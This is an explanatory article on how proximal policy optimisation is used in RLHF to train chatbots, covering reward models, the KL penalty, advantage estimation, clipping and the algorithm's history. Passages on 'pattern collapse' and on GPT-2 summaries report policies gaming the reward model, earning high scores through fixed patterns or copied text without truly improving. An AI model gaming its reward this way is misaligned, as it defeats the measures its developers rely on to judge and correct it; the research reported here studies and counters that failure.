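# Proximal policy optimisation in chatbot alignment, and how it extends human judgements to new questions

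## What problem does the reinforcement learning step solve?

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm. In reinforcement learning, a program makes many attempts at a task, receives a numerical reward for each, and changes so that it is more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that received higher rewards. Researchers at OpenAI published PPO in 2017 and tested it on simulated robots and video games. In 2022 the company used it to train InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT, to write answers that people would rate highly. The wider method, in which the reward comes from human judgements, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

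Unlike a video game, a conversation has no built-in score to use as a reward. Much of the work in RLHF therefore happens before PPO starts, in building a reward model that scores answers.

### A model that continues text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "learning" commonly splits into "learn" and "-ing" (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*). Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Given some text, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a three-token answer with token probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.36.

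In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. A language model is a policy in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. Calling the model a policy changes nothing inside it, but lets researchers treat writing an answer as a game of many moves and apply the algorithms they developed for games.

The probabilities initially come from pretraining. The model starts out random. The training procedure runs it over an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside the network) to raise the probability of whichever token came next. Zeng and colleagues report that Llama 3 was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens. In learning to predict so much text well, a model absorbs a great deal of grammar and fact.

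A freshly pretrained model is not yet an assistant. Asked for the capital of France, it may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because on the web one quiz question often follows another. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives this example and a real one. Given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the largest pretrained Llama 3.1 model correctly named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and the calendar. Tülu 3, a chat model that had also gone through the later training stages, answered in two sentences.

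The pretrained model therefore contained the fact but lacked the tendency to answer questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, attributes this to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

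### What imitation leaves undone

The obvious fix is to show the model examples of good answers. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write answers to a set of prompts, and the model trains on them with the same next-token objective as before. The main technical change, as Lambert describes it, is that only the answer's tokens count towards the loss, so the model learns to write replies rather than users' questions. SFT solves much of the problem. After it, the model responds to a question about France's capital with "The capital of France is Paris."

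Training a model to imitate human examples cannot distinguish serious mistakes from trivial ones. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues made this criticism of imitation in general in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a study of summaries that set the pattern for InstructGPT. Suppose that a human example reads "The war ended in 1648", and that the model gave "ended" and "1648" a probability of 10% each (counting each as one token). The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, so it is about 2.3 for both, even though replacing "ended" with "finished" would be harmless and any other year would make the sentence false.

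The same paper lists two more defects. First, the objective rewards the model for matching all the examples, including the poor ones. Second, the model always continues text that a person wrote during training, but continues its own text in use, so an early mistake can lead it into situations that no example covered. Lambert adds that imitation shows the model one answer to write, but no bad answers from which it could learn what to avoid.

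More and better examples would fix some of this, but they are expensive. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) also point out that there is no single correct answer to write down for qualities such as tone, politeness or creativity.

### Why people compare answers

Judging a behaviour is often easier than producing it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues built their method on this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), working with simulated robots and Atari games. Hardly anyone could control a simulated robot's joints well enough to make it do a backflip, but most people can see which of two video clips looks more like one. The clips lasted a second or two, a typical judgement took three to five seconds, and about an hour of a person's time was enough to teach the backflip. Christiano and colleagues asked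 for comparisons rather than scores because people found comparisons easier to give, at least in some of the tasks, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning.

With text, the rater sees a prompt and two or more answers and picks the best. Liu and colleagues reproduce a case from a public dataset called PRISM, in which somebody asked who the South African president was. One model replied only "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa in a full sentence and suggested checking a recent source, and the rater preferred that reply. The record holds the prompt, the two answers and the choice, but not the reason for it. The rater may have cared about the right name, the full sentence or the cautious advice, and only a large number of other comparisons can separate these possibilities.

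A rater's choice of an answer doesn't show that the answer is good. Lambert notes that all the answers on offer may be wrong, and the rater still picks the least bad one.

Judging is also hard for some tasks. To compare two summaries of a novel, a rater would have to read the novel. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, estimated that each such judgement would cost more than 50 times as much as one collected by their own method. They cut the book into passages, had a model summarise each, and asked raters about only one short stretch of text or one set of lower-level summaries at a time. The resulting summaries matched human ones for about 5% of books. The advantage of judging over writing therefore shrinks as answers become longer or more specialised.

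People disagree even about short texts. In a study by Stiennon and colleagues, two researchers comparing summaries of Reddit posts preferred the same one 73% of the time. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another at almost the same rate.

The larger obstacle is the number of judgements needed. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10⁵¹ different ten-token strings. Reinforcement learning tries only a tiny fraction of them, but it needs a reward for every attempt, and Christiano and colleagues judged it prohibitively expensive to have a person supply each one. They instead asked people about less than 1% of what the program did, and trained a second network to predict how people would have judged the rest.

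### From comparisons to a score

For language, that second network is the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Engineers usually make it from a language model by replacing the final layer, which turns the network's internal state into token probabilities, with a layer that has one output. Liu and colleagues write the score as a weighted sum. The network condenses the prompt and answer into a list of numbers (12,288 in the largest model of the GPT-3 family, from which InstructGPT came), multiplies each by a learned weight, and adds the results. Any text produces such a list, so the reward model returns a score for any answer to any question, even if no rater ever saw anything like it, but that score may not be reliable.

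No rater ever supplies a score, however, only choices. The link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired contests. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Then

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function, σ, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. If A scores higher by 1, it should win about 73% of the time, and if it scores higher by 3, about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

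Training turns the formula round and looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is about 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen answer 1 point higher than the rejected one, and about 1.31 if it scores it 1 point lower. Training then adjusts the scores in proportion to the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome, which is 27% in the first case and 73% in the second, so pairs in the wrong order move the scores much more than pairs in the right order. To get more comparisons from each prompt a rater read, Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank between four and nine answers at once. A ranking of nine contains 36 comparisons.

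The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves its predictions unchanged. For this reason, OpenAI shifted the finished scores in both papers so that human-written examples averaged zero. The predictions also stay the same if the same amount is added to the scores of all answers to a single question, because raters only compare answers to the same question. They never compare an answer about cooking with an answer about tax, so the data do not determine how scores for different questions relate.

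The model also simplifies how people choose. It implies that raters are almost certain to pick the higher-scoring answer if the gap in scores is large enough, but people misclick and misread however large the gap is. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that one judgement in ten was random. The model also puts all answers on one scale, although Lambert observes that measured preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. And if half the raters love long answers and the other half love short ones, the best fit gives both kinds the same score, as it would if nobody cared about length.

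### Putting the score to use

The simplest way to use a reward model is to generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. This method, called best-of-n sampling, does not change the language model itself. In an example from Lambert, four answers to one prompt score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and the user gets the first.

Best-of-n is easy to run and is a natural baseline for more elaborate methods. However, the model has to generate n answers to every question for as long as the system is in service, and the selection is limited to the kinds of answers the model already tends to write. If one answer in a hundred is excellent, a hundred samples include at least one excellent answer only 63% of the time. The reinforcement learning step changes the model's own probabilities so that it writes high-scoring answers on the first attempt more often.

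Training the policy is risky because the reward model learned from a particular range of answers and may give meaningless scores outside it. Engineers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model, usually as it stood after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and measure how far the policy has moved from this reference model, usually with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each output the policy produces, they calculate how many times more probable it is under the policy than under the reference model, then average the logarithms of these ratios.

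If the reference model opens its reply with "Yes" half the time and "No" half the time, and the trained policy opens with "Yes" 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It would be zero if training had not changed the probabilities. If the reference model opened with "Yes" only 1% of the time, the divergence would be about 3.8. The divergence is largest when the policy often writes what the reference model would hardly ever write.

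Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a multiple of this quantity from the reward. They wrote that this deduction, the KL penalty, keeps the policy from collapsing into one stock way of answering and keeps its answers close to those the reward model was trained on.

With these parts in hand, the procedure that Stiennon and colleagues used for summaries, and that Ouyang and colleagues extended to instructions of all kinds, has three stages:

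1. People write example answers, and SFT trains the pretrained model to imitate them.
2. The model writes several answers to each of many prompts, raters compare them, and the comparisons train the reward model.
3. The policy, which starts as a copy of the SFT model, answers a further set of prompts. The reward model scores each answer, and PPO adjusts the policy to raise the score less the KL penalty.

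Developers can repeat the second and third stages, collecting new comparisons on the improved policy's answers. During the third stage, no person reads the prompts or answers. The prompts come without human answers or ratings, and the reward model replaces the raters, scoring whatever the policy writes. But it gives only one number for a finished answer of perhaps several hundred tokens, and PPO must use that number to determine which token probabilities to raise and which to lower. How far the raters' judgements extend to questions they never saw depends on how this training changes the policy and on whether the reward model's scores are still right for the changed policy's answers.

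## How does proximal policy optimisation change what a chatbot says?

PPO trains a chatbot in rounds. In each round, it uses the reward model's scores for a batch of answers to work out which tokens in each answer did better or worse than usual. It then adjusts the policy's parameters to make the better tokens more probable and the worse ones less probable, and the adjusted policy writes the next batch. PPO only changes how often the policy writes things it already writes sometimes, so a useful kind of answer has to turn up by chance before training can make it common.

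### The four models

Proximal policy optimisation uses four networks. The policy generates the answers, the reward model scores them, and the frozen reference model gives the probability that each token would have had without this training. The value model, also called the critic, takes a partly written answer and predicts the reward still to come. Like the reward model, it outputs a single number, but it does so at every token and learns from the results of the current run rather than from raters' comparisons.

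PPO updates the policy and the value model and leaves the reward model and the reference model fixed. If each of the four has 7 billion parameters, stored in two bytes apiece, the weights alone take up 56 gigabytes. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), at Fudan University and ByteDance, examined PPO's components in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*. They named the coordination of four models as one reason RLHF was hard to train and scale up. Some programs save memory by making the value model an extra output on the policy's network, as *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes.

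### A reward for every token

Each round begins with a batch of prompts from a stored collection. Zheng and colleagues sampled 128 at a time from a collection of 28,000. The policy draws its tokens at random, so it may answer the same prompt differently in different rounds, and PPO uses these differences to train it.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of France, and the policy's answer is three tokens long: "Paris", a full stop, and the marker that ends an answer. The reward model gives this answer a score of 1.2. PPO attaches the score to the final token because the reward model scores only complete answers.

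It applies the KL penalty token by token, with β as the penalty's weight:

token reward = −β · log(π(token) / π_ref(token)), plus the answer's score if the token is the last.

Here π is the policy's probability and π_ref is the reference model's. If β is 0.1 and the three log-ratios are 0.2, 0.5 and −0.1, "Paris" is 1.22 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model, the full stop is 1.65 times as probable, and the end marker is 0.90 times as probable. The token rewards are −0.02, −0.05 and 1.21.

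The end marker receives a bonus of 0.01 because the policy was less likely to write it than the reference model was. A single token can receive a bonus, but the average penalty is never negative. This is because the average log-ratio over every token the policy might have written is the KL divergence, which cannot be less than zero.

A token's return is the sum of the rewards from that token to the end of the answer. The returns are 1.14 for "Paris", 1.16 for the full stop and 1.21 for the end marker. The return for "Paris" is also the reward for the whole answer, which is the score of 1.2 minus a total penalty of 0.06.

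In many reinforcement learning problems, a discount factor γ (gamma) makes later rewards count for less. Lambert reports that virtually all RLHF programs set γ to 1, which means no discount, because the score applies to the whole answer and there is no good reason to give its early tokens a smaller share. Even a γ of 0.99 would reduce the score of a 300-token answer to 5% of its value at the first token.

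### From rewards to probabilities

PPO belongs to a family of algorithms called policy gradient methods. Write θ for the policy's parameters and J(θ) for the average total reward of its answers. The gradient ∇J is the direction of change in θ that raises J fastest. It is hard to calculate directly, because the parameters affect the reward only through a random choice of tokens, and a choice between "Paris" and "The" has no slope to follow. An identity from calculus, ∇π = π ∇log π, gets round this by turning the gradient into an average that samples can estimate:

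∇J(θ) = average over sampled answers of Σₜ R · ∇log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ).

Here aₜ is the token at position t, sₜ is the text before it, and R is the answer's total reward. For each token the policy wrote, the formula takes the direction that would make the token more probable and multiplies it by the reward. The formula does not use the slope of the reward model, so the scores could come from any source.

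This estimate is correct on average but very noisy. A token cannot affect the rewards for earlier tokens, so we can easily remove some of the noise by replacing R with the return from position t onwards.

Subtracting a baseline from the return makes each update depend less on chance. Suppose that every answer in a batch scores between 5 and 6. The plain formula would push up the probability of every sampled answer, the poor ones only slightly less than the good ones. With unlimited samples, the shared part of this push would raise each token in proportion to its probability, and it would cancel out because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1. In a batch of 128 it doesn't cancel, so much of the update depends on which answers happened to be sampled. The same cancellation means that PPO can subtract from the return any number that does not depend on the chosen token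 without changing the average gradient.

### The value model and the advantage

The best-known baseline is the return the policy could expect at that point in the answer, which the value model predicts. A token's advantage is its return minus this prediction. For example, the value model might predict 0.8 before "Paris", 0.9 before the full stop and 1.3 before the end marker.

| | "Paris" | Full stop | End marker |
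|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio to the reference model | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Token reward | −0.02 | −0.05 | 1.21 |
| Return | 1.14 | 1.16 | 1.21 |
| Predicted value | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Advantage | 0.34 | 0.26 | −0.09 |

All three tokens belong to an answer with a good score, but PPO will make "Paris" and the full stop more probable and the end marker slightly less probable. After "Paris.", the value model predicted an average result of 1.3, but stopping there gave only 1.21. If the prediction is right, the policy gets a slightly better result on average when it adds something.

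The value model also removes the arbitrary offset that the raters' comparisons leave in the reward model's scores for each question. Like the reward model, it takes the question as input, so it can learn the offset, and subtracting its prediction from the score cancels the offset.

The advantages in the table rely on what actually happened in the rest of the answer. There is another way to judge a token, by the change in the value model's own prediction. Write rₜ for the token reward and Vₜ for the prediction before token t. The one-step error is

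δₜ = rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Vₜ,

with a value of zero after the last token. "Paris" cost 0.02 in penalty and raised the prediction from 0.8 to 0.9, so its δ is 0.08. The full stop raised it from 0.9 to 1.3, for a δ of 0.35. The end marker's δ is −0.09.

By this measure the full stop deserves most of the credit, and "Paris" little. That is sensible if the predictions are accurate and nonsense if they are not. The measure based on returns does not depend on the later predictions, but it credits "Paris" with everything that followed, including the luck of later random choices. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) blends the two:

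Aₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

The setting λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, each token's advantage is its own one-step error. At λ = 1, with no discount, the advantage is the return minus the predicted value, as in the table. Lambert gives 0.95 as a common choice, which makes the three advantages 0.33, 0.26 and −0.09.

The choice of λ matters in long answers, though hardly at all in a three-token one. At λ = 0.95, the gap between the final score and the value model's prediction affects the credit of a token 100 places earlier at only 0.6% of its full strength. Early tokens in long answers therefore get nearly all their credit through the value model's predictions. Zheng and colleagues, who used λ = 0.9, found that on a language model λ = 1 gave noisier estimates, while λ = 0 gave less noisy ones but made training numerically less stable.

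The value model trains alongside the policy. Its loss is the squared difference between each prediction and a target. The usual target is the advantage plus the old prediction, which equals the return when λ = 1. In the example, this training would raise the predictions for "Paris" and the full stop and lower the one for the end marker. Many programs also limit how far a prediction may move in one round. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a limit of 0.2 and gives the value loss a tenth of the weight of the policy's loss.

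### Several steps from the same answers

Long answers take time to write because the policy produces them one token at a time, so it would be wasteful to discard them after one small step. But the policy gradient formula holds only for answers that the current policy wrote, and each step changes the policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced PPO, reports that repeating the plain update on the same samples "often leads to destructively large policy updates".

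PPO corrects for the change with a probability ratio. Many papers call it r, but it is written ρ (rho) here to keep it apart from the reward:

ρₜ = π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ).

PPO multiplies each token's advantage, A, by a ratio, ρ, and updates the policy to raise the average of ρA. The ratio is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability at the start of the round, when the policy wrote it. If the updated policy would write a token 1.1 times as often as before, the token counts 1.1 times as much. Every ratio is 1 at the start of a round, so the gradient of ρA for the first step is the same as the plain policy gradient.

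By itself, this objective gives the policy a reason to change too much. A token with a positive advantage contributes more and more as its ratio grows, and a token that started at 1% could in principle reach a ratio of 100, all on the strength of one answer. Schulman and colleagues therefore replaced ρA with

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε) · A ),

where the clip function replaces any ratio below 1−ε with 1−ε and any ratio above 1+ε with 1+ε. With their usual ε (epsilon) of 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2.

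Suppose that at the start of the round, the policy opens half its replies to this prompt with "Paris" and half with "The". The network computes these probabilities from two raw numbers. If training could adjust those numbers directly, with a deliberately large step size of 1, the first step would raise "Paris" from 50% to 58% and lower "The" to 42%, bringing the ratio for "Paris" to 1.17. A second step would raise "Paris" to 66% and its ratio to 1.32.

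At that point clipping takes effect. If the ratio is 1.3, for example, the unclipped term is 1.3 × 0.34 = 0.442 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 0.34 = 0.408. The minimum is 0.408 and stays there however much further the ratio rises. The gradient is therefore zero, so "Paris" gets no further push up in this round.

Even with clipping, the ratio can move past the limit. The second step carried it past 1.2 because the gradient was still nonzero when the step began. Updates for other tokens can also change the ratio after its own gradient has become zero, because the same parameters determine the probability of every token.

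The end marker has an advantage of −0.09, so a ratio of 1.3 means that its probability has risen when it should have fallen. This can easily happen if another answer in the batch ended well and the update made endings more likely in general. The unclipped term is 1.3 × −0.09 = −0.117 and the clipped term is 1.2 × −0.09 = −0.108. The minimum is −0.117, which still changes with the ratio, so PPO continues to lower the end marker's probability.

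Without the minimum, PPO would use only the clipped term. The end marker's term would then be fixed at −0.108 with no gradient, so training could not correct the error. The minimum makes clipping one-sided. It removes the gain from moving a token further in the direction set by its advantage, but keeps any push that would bring the token back. At a ratio of 0.7, "Paris" would still get a push up, while the end marker, already 30% less probable, would get no further push down.

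PPO makes these updates on small groups of answers called minibatches, and may go through the whole batch several times. Zheng and colleagues trained on 32 answers at a time, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends four passes over each batch. The program then discards the answers, makes the updated policy the new π_old, and samples new answers for the next round.

The limits are proportional to a token's probability, so they restrict rare tokens the most. A token at 50% can rise by ten percentage points, while a token at 0.01% can rise by only 0.002 points. Lambert points out that this can restrict rare but important tokens, such as a key step in an argument that the policy seldom takes.

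### Clipping and the KL penalty

Clipping and the KL penalty both keep the policy close to another model. Clipping compares the policy with its own version from the start of each round, so it controls how fast the policy changes but not how far it moves over many rounds. For example, a token whose probability starts at 1% and grows by a fifth each round will reach 38% after 20 rounds, without exceeding the limit of 1.2 times its starting probability in any round.

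The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves in total from the reference model, because the reference model stays fixed. With β at 0.1, if a token's probability has risen from 1% to 38%, the penalty subtracts 0.36 from the reward each time the token appears. The increase will last only if the token raises the score by a comparable amount. Over a long run, the penalty and the gain in score balance at a point given by an exact formula.

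The KL penalty cannot replace clipping. The program usually calculates the penalty once, when the chatbot generates its answers, and keeps it fixed while updating the policy. If the third update in a round changes the policy too much, the penalty will not reflect this until the next batch.

The term "KL penalty" can be confusing because it refers to two different things. In the original PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues tried a KL penalty in place of clipping, and it did worse in their tests. It measured the distance from the previous round's policy, so, like clipping, it limited how fast the policy changed. The KL penalty in RLHF, often written with the same symbol, measures the distance from the reference model.

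In chatbot training, the KL penalty has often mattered more than clipping. Lambert notes that developers frequently take only one gradient step per batch, in which case every ratio is exactly 1 when the step is taken and clipping never acts. Tülu 3, however, made four passes over each batch for its models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, and reduced this to one for its 405-billion-parameter model to keep training stable. Zheng and colleagues, who took several steps, found that changing the clipping range had little effect and that clipping did not stabilise training the way the KL penalty did.

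Developers have set β in different ways. According to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from a 2026 course on RLHF, the first work to apply the method to language models, in 2019, chose a target for the divergence and adjusted β to meet it. A controller raised β by up to 2% per update if the policy had drifted beyond the target, and lowered it if the policy was closer than the target. This made runs comparable, since each ended at about the same distance from its starting point. Developers later moved to a small fixed β, such as 0.05, although in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* β still starts at 0.05 and adapts from there.

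### What keeps a run stable

The formulas leave many implementation choices open, and some of these determine whether a training run succeeds. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) lists such choices, compiled while trying to match the learning curves of OpenAI's 2019 code. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) lists those behind the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues, and reproduces its results on openly available models of several sizes.

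In *Secrets of RLHF* (2023), Zheng and colleagues first ran a plain version of PPO on a Chinese model with 7 billion parameters. The training loss stabilised and the reward model's scores rose, but neither people nor GPT-4 found the answers correspondingly better. The policy had fallen into a few fixed patterns that earned abnormally high scores, which the team called pattern collapse.

Three measurements gave warning of the problem, but the score and the loss, which engineers would naturally watch, did not. The answers grew longer, the divergence from the reference model rose, and perplexity fell, which means that the policy was writing text to which it assigned high probability. Zheng and colleagues recommended monitoring these three measurements during training.

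The team then tried the known remedies one at a time. Dividing the rewards by their running standard deviation made no difference. Subtracting the mean as well, and cutting off extreme values, made training steadier. With a tight cut-off, length and divergence still rose slowly, and the team concluded that collapse would come later. Limiting the advantages in a similar way had a similar effect. A bonus for varied output could work, but changing one of its settings by only 10% made the run fail.

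The researchers came to regard the token-level KL penalty, with a weight of 0.05, as the critical remedy. It allowed much longer training, and the answers improved even though the policy's divergence from the original model stayed close to zero. Anthropic had used a weight of 0.001 and reported no significant effect, perhaps because its penalty was too weak.

The team combined the remedies that worked into a recipe called PPO-max, and training with it ran for 10,000 steps without collapse. Raters then compared English answers from the PPO-max model and the SFT model. On harmful prompts, they preferred the PPO-max answer 62% of the time and the SFT answer 5%. On ordinary requests, the figures were 44% and 30%. These comparisons show that the whole recipe worked, but not how much each part contributed. The team tested individual parts on one size of model, mostly with a subset of the Chinese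 data, and stopped many runs once it had seen enough to compare them. The team's ranking of the remedies is therefore a reasonable guide to similar set-ups but weak evidence about much larger models.

Reward normalisation is still common. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025), for instance, standardised each score against the previous 1,000. This smooths the updates and gives β a consistent meaning, since a penalty of 0.1 is trivial if scores vary by tens of points but overwhelming if they vary by hundredths.

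Researchers agree less about how to start the value model. According to Lambert, InstructGPT set the standard by starting it as a copy of the reward model, which has already learned what scores well. But the reward model was trained to score finished answers, and the value model has to score partial ones. Zheng and colleagues found that a copy of the SFT model did about as well in the end, and that training was more stable if they trained the value model alone before updating the policy. *Probing Preference Representations* followed this advice and updated only the value model for the first 30 steps.

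*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), by contrast, found that freezing the policy for 25 steps gave significantly worse results than letting it learn alongside the value model, even though a value model copied from an ordinary reward model took 20 to 30 steps to become accurate. Both findings can be true, because Zheng and colleagues looked for smooth training curves, while the later paper measured the reward that the policy reached. It instead trained the reward model from the start to score partial answers consistently, so that a copy could serve as a value model straight away.

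The placement of the score causes problems when answers run too long. Developers usually cap the length to save computing time, and an answer that reaches the cap breaks off mid-sentence. The reward model was trained on complete answers, so its scores for these fragments are unpredictable, but PPO still trains on them. Lambert advises scoring only the answers that reach their end marker and giving the others a fixed penalty.

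The way the program averages the loss also affects how much each token influences training. If it averages within each answer and then across answers, as in Zeng and colleagues' version of PPO, a token in a 100-token answer has five times the influence of a token in a 500-token answer. If it averages over all tokens in the batch, each token counts equally, so longer answers have more influence overall. Lambert finds no method that is best everywhere, and says that RLHF developers often choose whichever gives the steadiest loss.

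To speed up training, developers now commonly use one program to write the answers and another to train the model on them. The two programs round numbers differently, so they can give the same token different probabilities even when their parameters are identical. As a result, the answers come from a slightly different policy than the one being trained. A common correction multiplies each token's loss by the ratio of the two probabilities, capped at a value such as 2 to stop a single token from dominating.

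These small differences accumulate in agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Lambert reports that this drift, rather than drift from the reference model, has become the usual cause of failure in training agents. A team that included Lambert tested a small KL penalty on an agent that works in a computer terminal. The penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the team set β to zero in its final recipe.

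## Why was this algorithm chosen, and is it still used?

PPO suited language models reasonably well when OpenAI first applied it to them in 2019, and the company's researchers were already using it. Later experiments suggested that a chatbot can learn from a reward model with a much simpler algorithm. Several laboratories that publish their methods have switched to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or close variants of it. GRPO is based on PPO and keeps its clipping, but has no value model. The developers of ChatGPT and Claude have not disclosed enough to show which algorithm they use.

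### What the job demands

The score arrives only when an answer is complete, and it provides no gradient with respect to the token probabilities, so the algorithm has to learn by trial and error. Generating answers is slow, so it helps to make more than one update from each batch. The networks are also so large that a method suited to a small robot controller may need far too much computation.

When Schulman and colleagues introduced PPO in 2017, they explained what was wrong with the existing algorithms. They had robots and video games in mind, and some of their objections apply to language better than others.

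Q-learning trains a network to predict how much reward each possible action will eventually bring, then picks the action with the highest prediction. It can learn from old attempts, including those of a different policy, so it needs fewer samples. Schulman and colleagues objected that it failed on many simple problems and was poorly understood. It played Atari games well, but nobody had shown that it could control robots, whose joints move by continuous amounts.

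The point about robots does not apply to text, since choosing a token is more like pressing a button than moving a joint. The greater difficulty with using Q-learning for text is that a pretrained language model outputs probabilities, so it would have to be trained to predict reward instead. A policy gradient method can adjust the probabilities directly. Researchers had still tried Q-learning on text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2019 experiment that applied a modified form of it to dialogue, and takes the idea of the KL penalty from the same line of work.

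The plain policy gradient can use any score and adjusts the probabilities directly. But it makes only one update per batch before it needs new samples, and Schulman and colleagues considered it inefficient in its use of data and not robust.

Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), PPO's immediate predecessor, does limit how far the policy moves. It maximises the same average of ρA as PPO, subject to a hard limit on the average KL divergence between the new policy and the old one. To find the best step, TRPO approximates the objective with a straight line and the divergence with a quadratic curve, then solves the resulting equations with an iterative method called conjugate gradient. The quadratic curve depends on every pair of parameters, and a table of those pairs would have about 6 × 10¹⁷ entries for a network of 774 million parameters, the size that Ziegler and colleagues trained. Conjugate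 gradient avoids writing out the table, but each update takes several extra passes through the network. Schulman and colleagues added that TRPO does not work with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, or with a policy and value model that share parameters.

PPO was designed to achieve TRPO's reliability using only ordinary gradients, with just a few lines changed in a plain policy gradient program. In theory, this suits language models, but the evidence that it worked came from much smaller networks.

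### What the 2017 experiments tested

Schulman and colleagues compared ways to limit how much the policy changes on seven simulated robot tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk or balancing a pendulum. They ran each version three times on each task, for a million time steps per run. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1, and averaged each version's scores over its 21 runs.

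| Limit on the policy's change | Settings tried | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | ε = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.76, 0.82, 0.70 |
| KL penalty with an adaptive weight | target divergence 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.68, 0.74, 0.71 |
| KL penalty with a fixed weight | weight 0.3, 1, 3, 10 | 0.62, 0.71, 0.72, 0.69 |
| None | – | −0.39 |

These results strongly support having some limit, since every version with one did far better than the version without. The unlimited version's negative average exaggerates the difference, though, because it comes from a single task, a running figure called the half-cheetah, on which that version ended up much worse than random. The evidence for clipping over a penalty is weaker. Clipping at 0.2 beat the best penalty by 0.08, but clipping at 0.3 did worse than several of the penalties, and with only three runs per task, these differences could be due to chance.

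The researchers compared PPO with two other algorithms on 49 Atari games. PPO earned the highest average reward over the whole of training in 30 games, compared with 18 for ACER, a more complicated algorithm that stores and reuses old attempts. Over the last 100 attempts, ACER had the highest average in 28 games and PPO in 19. PPO learned quickly but did not usually finish ahead, and its main advantage over ACER was simplicity.

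None of these experiments involved language. The robot policies had two hidden layers of 64 units, or a few thousand parameters, and started out acting at random. The first language model that OpenAI trained with PPO was more than 100,000 times as large and could already write fluent English.

### How PPO reached language models

That model was a version of GPT-2, which Ziegler and colleagues trained on four tasks. Two involved continuing a passage from a book, one in a cheerful tone and the other with vivid physical description. The other two involved summarising news articles and Reddit posts. Raters saw four outputs at a time and picked the best.

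The style tasks needed only 5,000 comparisons. After training, raters preferred the new model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. For summaries, the team collected 60,000 comparisons, and the model learned to copy whole sentences while skipping irrelevant openings. Raters liked the results better than summaries that people had written, but not better than the first three sentences of the article. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. If so, PPO had trained the model to produce what raters rewarded, and a different algorithm would not have helped.

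Continually updating the human comparisons during training helped more with summaries than with style. For summaries of Reddit posts, raters preferred a policy trained with updated comparisons 71% of the time over one whose reward model was trained only on the original model's outputs. The two policies did equally well on the style tasks.

In describing its method, the paper introduces PPO in one line and does not compare it with other algorithms. The team used PPO2, a version from OpenAI's existing code library, with four passes over each batch, no discounting, and default values for most other settings. When OpenAI released PPO2 in 2017 as a faster version for graphics processors, it called PPO its default reinforcement learning algorithm. Lambert notes that the company also used PPO for OpenAI Five, the system that mastered the video game Dota 2.

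PPO reached the GPT-2 experiments through people as well as code. Alec Radford was an author of both the PPO paper and the GPT-2 experiments. Paul Christiano, another author of the GPT-2 experiments, had led the 2017 work on robots and Atari games, which came out a month before PPO. That work used TRPO for the robots and a different policy gradient method for the games, with the same kind of learned reward, so learning from comparisons did not depend on PPO.

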